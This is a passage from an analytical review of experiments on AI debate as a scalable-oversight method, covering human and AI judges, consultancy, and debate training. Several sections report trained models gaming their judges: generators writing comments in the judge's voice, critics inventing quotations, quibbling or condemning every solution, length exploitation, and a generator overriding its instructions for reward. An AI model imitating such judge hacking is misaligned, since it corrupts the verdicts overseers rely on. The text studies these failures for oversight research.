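The "more persuasive" debaters were also better in other ways. The best predictor of a debater's rating was its language model, and better models differ in more than persuasive skill. The stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations were genuine. Accuracy probably rose partly because these debaters were better at finding evidence, a skill that an honest debater can use more fully than a dishonest one.

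Selecting among drafts isolates persuasion better, because the underlying model stays the same. This selection also raised accuracy, but the link between persuasion and accuracy was weaker when a model other than the judge chose the drafts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine tasks, including questions from QuALITY. They also found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, but the gain was smaller, and selecting among drafts had little effect.

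There is less evidence from human judges. In an additional experiment, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates in which a version of Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 argued against a copy of itself. With AI judges, these weaker debaters had Elo ratings of 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main debater, GPT-4-Turbo. Over 519 verdicts, including those on consultancies, people were less accurate with both weaker debaters than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo. This gives limited support to the finding in the paper's title.

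But accuracy did not rise steadily with the rating. People did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, although their ratings were 139 points apart. Claude 2.1 was rated only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo, yet people did clearly worse with it. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and AI judges probably differ in what persuades them. The comparison with the main test also involves different questions, which may have been harder.

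Selection among drafts had no obvious effect on people either. Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with GPT-4 models, the first without selection. Across all the experiments with these models, people who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, including 88% with the fully optimised debaters of the main test. The questions varied, so these figures could hide a small benefit. For human judges, the experiments support the claim that debates between copies of a strong model work better than debates between copies of a weaker one, but they don't establish that making a given model more persuasive makes people more accurate.

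### Persuasion without an opponent

By contrast, as Khan and colleagues made lone consultants more persuasive, the AI judge became less accurate. The optimisation helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. In these experiments, then, greater persuasiveness helped the judge only when an equal could contest the arguments.

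Part of the harm may have come from an unusually trusting judge. A consultant defends the correct answer half the time, so

judge accuracy = ½ × (success rate when right + 1 − success rate when wrong).

Suppose the judge believes 95% of consultants who are right and 85% of those who are wrong. Its accuracy is then ½ × (95% + 15%) = 55%. If it believes every consultant, accuracy falls to 50%, whatever the quality of the arguments. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that Khan and colleagues' AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The accuracy of a judge this trusting can fall only slightly before it reaches 50%, but the judge also has no defence against a consultant who lies more skilfully.

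He and others later repeated the comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using a better-calibrated AI judge and debaters trained to win. Stronger debaters again led to significantly higher accuracy, and only debate showed this effect. Stronger consultants did not significantly reduce accuracy in the one-round version, where the trend was slightly upward. The fall in accuracy may therefore depend on the judge and the format.

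Human judges are less trusting than that AI judge, but Michael and colleagues found that a human consultant who lies skilfully and has no opponent misleads them too. In the later experiment, people were less accurate in consultancies, again mainly because of consultants who argued for the wrong answer.

### Letting the judge ask questions

Habermas's second presupposition is that everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, but a judge who only reads the debate has no such opportunity. Khan and colleagues compared finished debates with interactive ones, in which the judge could ask for clarification or question either debater after a round. Human judges were equally accurate in both, while AI judges were slightly less accurate when they could intervene.

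Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. But it fits the restoration reading fairly well, since on that reading the opponent asks the questions the judge would ask if she knew enough, and her own questions may add little. The drawback is that her participation, which Habermas's account requires, made no measurable difference to the result.

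The researchers' analysis of the 161 wrong verdicts supports the same conclusion. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get important evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Judges often asked for it, but when the consultant gave none, they could not tell whether any existed, whereas an opponent who had read the story would know.

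When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the usual problem was a weak case for the truth. The debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of these debates and had not responded adequately to its opponent in 26%. Judges had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence in 25%, and had drawn an invalid inference in only 2%. These categories overlap. The figures suggest that judges could usually follow the reasons they heard, and that better debaters could supply better reasons.

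Questions may still be useful in other settings. In pilot debates without them, Michael and colleagues found that the judge's basic misunderstandings sometimes went uncorrected, much as in Irving and Askell's debate about computer science. Such misunderstandings are less likely with a story about an alien ship than with a technical subject.

### The part that verified quotations play

Quotations from the text may have helped the judges in these debates more than the arguments did. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made them less accurate because it gave the side with the wrong answer more ways to mislead. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, people likewise benefited from excerpts but not from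 the arguments that came with them. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

This complicates the restoration reading. A quotation that contradicts a false answer is a good reason to reject it, so a judge persuaded by the quotation still meets Habermas's standard. But the benefit then comes largely from having two opponents search the text for evidence, as in the 2018 experiment where they revealed pixels. The arguments may matter more on some questions, such as the one about the alien ship story, where both writers used the same quotation and only their arguments could give the judge a reason to choose between the two answers.

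Verification confirms only that the quoted words are in the story, so the opponent must still expose misleading excerpts. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent could do little without verification. A debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell which version was real. At first, the AI judges trusted quotations that had failed the check as much as those that had passed, and the marks made a difference only after the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions.

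Verification also does not cover a debater's general knowledge. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may know things they cannot easily cite and that no tool can easily verify.

### A gap in information only

When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, the judge and the debaters differed only in access to the text. A human judge could also follow almost any point about a short story once she saw the right passage. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" He pointed out that the answer in these tests was knowledge, but that it might differ for a task that requires reasoning. Khan and colleagues found that debate had no general benefit when they hid nothing from AI judges.

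The questions were also unusually clear, because the researchers kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous. The ethicist Sandra Wachter told Quanta Magazine that the results may not carry over to subjects with complicated or highly nuanced answers.

The debaters' training also limits these results. The language models had learned from human feedback, which tends to reward honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers and rewriting the instructions, some of which said that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. Any remaining reluctance to defend wrong answers would have added to the truthful side's advantage for a reason unrelated to debate. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with deceptive models.

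These results come from the models of 2023 and early 2024. Researchers still use the design, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), but today's systems are much more capable than GPT-4-Turbo. A newer model would probably choose better quotations for the correct answer, which would remove the most common cause of mistaken verdicts in debates. It would probably also find better quotations to make a wrong answer look right.

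## Experiments in which judges hold prior beliefs or see all the evidence

The judges in the story experiments couldn't see the text, so the debaters could help by quoting from it. But the homeowner may have every record and photograph and still not see what they imply, or she may have believed for years that the wall is sound. An opposing debater would have to supply reasoning she can't do herself in the first case, and change her mind in the second.

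### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on both kinds of question. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and expert knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

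When an article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. On the text questions with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate (*p* = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro did not differ significantly, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helped these two judges little or not at all.

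Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task. Since the judges did about as well with no help as with debate, much of that lead must come from the harm consultants did when they defended wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. When both sides write at the same time, a one-round debate ends before either has answered the other. The restoration reading depends on the exchange of objections and replies, but it is hard to credit these judges' results to that exchange.

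In another comparison, the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as the homeowner's adviser does. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Adding an opponent made judges much more likely to notice when the model had chosen wrongly, but it also led some of them to reject the model's answer when it was right. For the strongest judge, these effects roughly cancelled out on the questions with nothing hidden, while weaker judges were less accurate with an opponent than without one.

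### People with settled views on COVID-19

AI judges may not respond to arguments as people do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, looked for people who already had opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States, shortlisted 158 who gave clear and consistent answers, and kept 68. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

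The researchers selected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge called a claim true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which the judge could question. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation from the web. The judges could not consult the sources, so in this experiment too they had less information than the AI systems.

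| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (*p* < 0.01). Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant, because they also improved after talking to a single consultant.

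The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so a person's general outlook did little to predict their answers on particular claims. Some true claims, such as the one about cloth masks, fit a sceptic's outlook. The experiment shows that debate can help people who distrust official advice about as much as people who trust it. It provides less evidence on whether debate can overcome errors that come from that distrust.

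The comparison with consultancy has a serious flaw, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate, which suggests they didn't know much more about the claims. But careful people may still gain more from hearing two sides, so some of the 10-point difference may be due to the judges rather than the debate format.

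The debaters seem to have relied more on evidence than on rapport or stories. Two AI models that rated the transcripts agreed that about two thirds of the debates used conflicting evidence to persuade, and they rarely found the other two tactics. This slightly eases the concern about rhetoric, though some of the evidence came from misinformation sites.

### Unfamiliar science and a stronger debater

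Carro and colleagues ran five experiments and collected one judgment from each of 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, exascale supercomputers and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true statement and one false. One pair combines the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

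Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debater defending the false statement also had to argue consistently from a broader falsehood, in this case that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Its opponent could rebut that by citing Concorde. Like the commitment rule in the 2018 image experiment, this requirement probably made lying harder.

Before the debate, participants said which of two general statements about the topic they believed. The researchers kept the numbers who were right and wrong roughly equal, so accuracy started near chance and they could see beliefs shift in either direction.

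| Condition | Judges | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The last row shows whether people could apply what they learned to other questions. For example, someone who has accepted that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues point out that the two debate groups finished within a point of each other, and suggest that the benefit transfers. But the uncertainty on that difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the groups could differ in either direction by nearly as much as the 16-point gain itself. Their similar scores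 are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

### Whose minds changed

Both human experiments show a pattern that is not visible in the average gains. Converting the percentages in the two papers to counts gives the share of people who switched answers among those who were initially right and among those who were initially wrong.

| Experiment | Condition | First answer wrong, then right | First answer right, then wrong |
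|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% of 165 | 15% of 283 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% of 173 | 31% of 275 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% of 54 | 11% of 38 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% of 39 | 44% of 41 |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken people than consultancy did. Its advantage came from people who started out right and stayed right, so the opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning true beliefs.

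A consultant defends the truth only about half the time, however, so its overall rate mixes good and bad advice. In the COVID-19 experiment, a consultant arguing for the truth changed the minds of 75% of judges who had been wrong, compared with 45% in debates. A consultant arguing for a falsehood changed the minds of 51% of judges who had been right, compared with 15% in debates. Having an opponent made both true and false arguments less persuasive, but the reduction was proportionally much larger for false ones. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges behaved similarly when the stronger model chose its own answer.

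This partly supports the restoration reading. Which side was right had more influence on whether people changed their minds when an opponent was present. But more than half of the mistaken judges in each experiment heard the case for the truth and rejected it. The homeowner who is wrongly sure about her wall might do better with one honest adviser than with a debate, if she could tell the adviser was honest.

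Firmly held beliefs were hard to change. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of people who started with a false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, a large gain but still below the 50% expected from guessing. People who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than the rest, but this difference was not significant either.

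A single adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the consultancies about unfamiliar science, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose from 58% to 68%. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that debate brought confidence closer to accuracy and that consultancy moved it further away.

Highly confident judges were right more often. When Carro and colleagues combined judges from several of their experiments, 61% of them were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. The COVID-19 judges were overconfident even after debates, especially when they felt more than 80% sure.

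### How much the 16-point gain can support

After the debates, 39 of the 92 judges still chose the false statement, so 57.6% were right. Verdicts with that accuracy would be a noisy signal for training an AI system and a poor basis for a decision about a wall.

The *p*-value of .028 compares the same people before and after a debate, not debate with consultancy. After their sessions, the 92 people in the debate group were 57.6% accurate and the 80 in the consultancy group were 48.8% accurate. With groups of that size, such a gap could easily arise by chance. Finding a significant gain after debate but not after consultancy is weaker than finding that debate did better.

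The debate group also started low, with 41.3% of first answers right, compared with 48.5% across all the human experiments. The low start looks partly like bad luck, and accuracy would tend to drift back towards 50% if people simply guessed again. But this cannot explain the whole improvement. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 switched to the correct one. About 13 or 14 would have done so if people with right and wrong first answers had been equally likely to switch.

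Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant on its own. The headline gain of 16 points is therefore the largest of three. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is a more realistic estimate than 16, and the larger sample makes it less likely to be due to chance.

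The experiment also did not isolate reasoning. No document was hidden from the judges, but Claude Opus 4.5 knew facts about aviation and computing that they did not. They could not check what it told them, and they lacked even the verified quotations used in the story experiments. That people improved at all in these conditions counts in debate's favor, but we cannot tell from their verdicts whether they followed an inference or simply learned a fact, such as that Concorde had carried passengers.

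### Votes help and conversation does not

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges were given more weight, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (*p* = .028).

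The researchers formed these groups after the experiments, from people whose answers they had already analysed, so the votes are not independent evidence that debate helps. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, but this difference is too small to recommend weighting.

The improvement from voting is roughly what the jury theorem predicts. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time should reach a correct majority 63% of the time. The judges in these groups didn't hear each other's reasons, so the extra accuracy came from errors cancelling out.

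In another experiment, 127 people read debates and then discussed them online, which gave them a chance to add reasons. They talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, with six people switching to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. But average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

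Participants in a third version talked with two AI models that took opposite sides. They improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

The human group chats came closest to discourse in these experiments. The participants were equals, could question each other and were free to change sides, but talking did not help them. Discussion had helped the students with the card puzzle, but they could check a solution once someone explained it. People discussing 1970s aviation policy had only the debate they had just read, and equal standing does little for a group when nobody in it has the missing fact or a way to test it.

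### AI judges and the meaning of agreement

Debate had no consistent effect on Carro and colleagues' AI judges. Without special instructions, most of the judges could already answer many of the questions. After debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant drop), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these judges had little to learn. They compare their result with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found no gain on code and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

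To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. With this instruction, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than resisting good arguments. Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. Their GPT-4o judges, which imitated the human participants, were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters had information about the judge.

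The order of the arguments sometimes mattered more than their content. When instructed to hold the true general belief, Gemma 3 4B was right 94.8% of the time if the correct argument came first and 29.3% if it came second.

Carro and colleagues then let panels of AI judges discuss the debates. Some panels had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models with different demographic profiles. In each panel, the researchers gave the true general belief to either a bare majority or the largest possible minority. They recorded how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion.

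| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 identical | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical judges, minority judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong answer, even though they had been more confident. If that held generally, it would count against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But this gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it reversed in the mixed panels. The contrast between mixed and identical panels was significant only with seven judges, and either the models or the profiles could have caused it, because the researchers varied both together.

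The evidence for conformity is much firmer. In panels of three identical judges, 25.1% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The majority's size was not evidence for its answer, because the experimenters had assigned that answer to more copies of the same model. People sometimes have better grounds for deferring to a majority, since agreement between people who reached an answer independently is evidence for it.

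An agent that gives in to a majority may not even be convinced. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked AI models questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without offering an argument. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of the agents adopted it. The researchers searched the internal activity of those agents for the original intermediate step, here Spain. It was far more detectable than an unrelated alternative in one model, moderately more in two, and barely more in the fourth. Ni and Zou warn that such a trace is not a belief, but it suggests that a model can state the majority's answer while still processing the intermediate step behind its own.

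*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 human group chats about the card puzzle with chats among groups of three AI models. People conform too, but the AI models followed majorities more closely, and cards that only one member had chosen were less likely to come up again in their chats. Among people who had solved the puzzle alone, 20% ended the discussion with a wrong answer. For groups of identical AI models, the figure ranged from 12% to 79%, depending on the model.

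A panel fails Habermas's standard if it becomes unanimous because the minority gave in when outnumbered, even if its verdict is correct. Identical judges may also agree only because they share a blind spot.

Accuracy also fell, from 49.0% to 44.0%, when panels of three identical judges had to reach a consensus, partly because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. Panels that voted instead reached 53.8%. Someone using several AI judges would therefore do better to collect their verdicts before the judges talk to each other.

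## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In nearly all the experiments with human judges, the debaters were either people or existing language models told to argue. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters on the judges' verdicts, which makes any winning argument more common, whether it is a good reason or a trick. A model told to persuade uses tactics it already has, but training can also discover tactics nobody thought of.

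A small bias in the judge can therefore grow into the main way of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debater wins 53% of debates when it adds "any expert would agree" and 50% when it doesn't. If each round of training makes a habit more common in proportion to its success, the odds of using the phrase grow by a factor of 53/50 = 1.06 per round. If the phrase starts in 1% of debates, it appears in 77% after 100 rounds and 98% after 150. The phrase also works on any topic, whereas the report of subsidence helps only in a debate about that wall.

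AI judges do have such biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judge models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

All the training experiments below use AI judges, so they don't show how people would respond to trained debaters. The experiment with rhetorical devices found that people have weaknesses too, but Khan and colleagues' results suggest that people and AI judges are persuaded by different things. The training experiments are still relevant to the original proposal, because its designers expected that a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates, and a debater could learn to exploit that model without ever fooling a person.

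### Early attempts with hidden stories

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an early attempt to train debaters to win. Versions of the company's Claude 2 model argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. A debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the alternative.

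The debaters became more convincing, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and judge accuracy. The judge was also trained, on the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures are pooled over the same debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. A judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael got a better result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from the earlier story experiments. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters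 than with the same model before this training.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants trained without an opponent tended to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge both groups. The debaters' success with GPT-4o correlated almost perfectly with their success with the original judge (0.98), while the correlation for consultants was much weaker (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned partly what worked on the judge they trained with.

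But the debaters' replies to each other contributed little. The researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

In the third row, the judge compared two cases written independently of each other. Most of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. The restoration reading depends on an equal questioning the speaker, but in this experiment that questioning added at most about two points.

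### A generator and a critic on mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, replaced hidden stories with difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, and judge hacking is one form of it. The game ran as follows:

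1. A generator wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. A critic, which was the same model in another role, wrote a critique of the solution.
3. A weaker judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's was the rest. If six votes accepted the answer, the generator got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
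5. Training updated the shared model in both roles but never changed the judge.

The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure results. For comparison, they trained one model against the judge without a critic, and another with the true answers as its reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
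| True answers | 77.3% |

With the unrounded figures, the critic recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one. The gain itself is only about two percentage points. It comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and a single run with true answers sets the upper end of the gap.

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy fell after its peak, while its reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer training without a critic on problems whose answers nobody knows would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop training.

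To follow the judge's performance, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. If the judge accepts *a* correct and *c* incorrect answers, and rejects *b* correct and *d* incorrect ones, the coefficient is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the incorrect ones. Later it accepts 74 correct and 20 incorrect ones. The generator's average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94, but the coefficient has fallen from 0.73 to 0.34.

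In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one. Some of that delay may reflect slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the generator.

The generator without a critic learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In another test, using a fifth of the training problems, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

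### Rewards override instructions

Under the usual instructions, the critic was supposed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It had learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, and also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic told to make the strongest case against the solution came to behave the same way.

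The same pressure also favoured correct answers. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training against the judge then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator without the instruction. Designers therefore can't meet Habermas's condition of sincerity by asking for honest speech if the reward favours something else.

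Debate can also improve a judge's verdicts when the debaters don't behave like participants in discourse. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. The generator then hacked the judge sooner, but allowing the generator to rebut the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. This happened even though the critic routinely invented quotations and the generator replied in capital letters and accusatory language.

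### Critics that object to everything

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on easier problems. The generator's accuracy rose in every run. With a weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on true answers. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to tell apart.

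Meanwhile the verdicts got much worse. In the version where the critic spoke twice, the weak judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It sometimes said in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its second, when the generator could no longer reply. A judge as capable as the debaters also began rejecting more correct solutions, though more slowly.

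The answers improved even though the judge was rejecting correct ones, probably because training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions still score higher on average, so the generator learns to produce them. That may be enough for someone who only uses the trained system, but a person who trusted the judge's verdicts would reject four out of five correct solutions.

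Wells and colleagues present their results as preliminary. The main comparison used a single random seed, and they worked harder on the debate instructions than on those for the condition without a critic.

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by selecting among drafts. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged the combinations, and the researchers calculated what would happen if a debater always used the best of several drafts. This let them strengthen one side without changing the other.

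On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but it made almost no difference whether the critic used an ordinary draft or its most damaging one. A rebuttal round helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Gould and colleagues had too few questions to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Still, the result fits poorly with the restoration reading, because the critic helped without being optimised as hard as the generator.

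### Why the results differ

| Study | How the debaters improved | Effect on answers | What happened to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Training, with critiques of up to 150 words | Higher peak, which lasted | Verdicts stayed reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Training, with longer critiques | Accuracy rose | Rejected more correct answers |
| Gould and colleagues | Selection among drafts | A critic usually helped | A critic reduced judge hacking on two of three tasks |

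Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it speaks last. The two-turn game at Google DeepMind has both features too, yet the judge performed well there, so they can't be the whole explanation.

The most likely reason for the different results is that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited the length of critiques, while Wells and colleagues allowed several hundred words per turn. Before Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added the limit, their critic's messages grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They think training with debate probably leads to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players.

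The difficulty of the problems may matter too. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model that Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of its problems, and they had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to point out but is still rewarded only for rejections.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, without any training, even a critic with an advantage over the judge helped only if the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. The weak judge that gave in to emotive language seems not to have done this.

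Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic is enough, but in preliminary tests at Google DeepMind, training against a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that selecting among drafts of one answer cannot teach a generator a trick that works on every question. Long training can teach such a trick, and a critic that never changes can't learn to expose it.

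Even a well-trained critic may struggle to convince a judge of the truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used true answers to train one critic to classify solutions, which it learned to do reasonably well. They rewarded another for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

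### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in a theoretical study of judge hacking, showed that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, and argued that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

In the earlier example of counting primes, Alice loses because the judge knows that 91 is not prime. If the judge wrongly believed that it was, Alice would win, even if the judge were right about the other 1,023 numbers. Alice can choose which number to lie about, and a trained debater can likewise choose the rare claims that the judge gets wrong, so the judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

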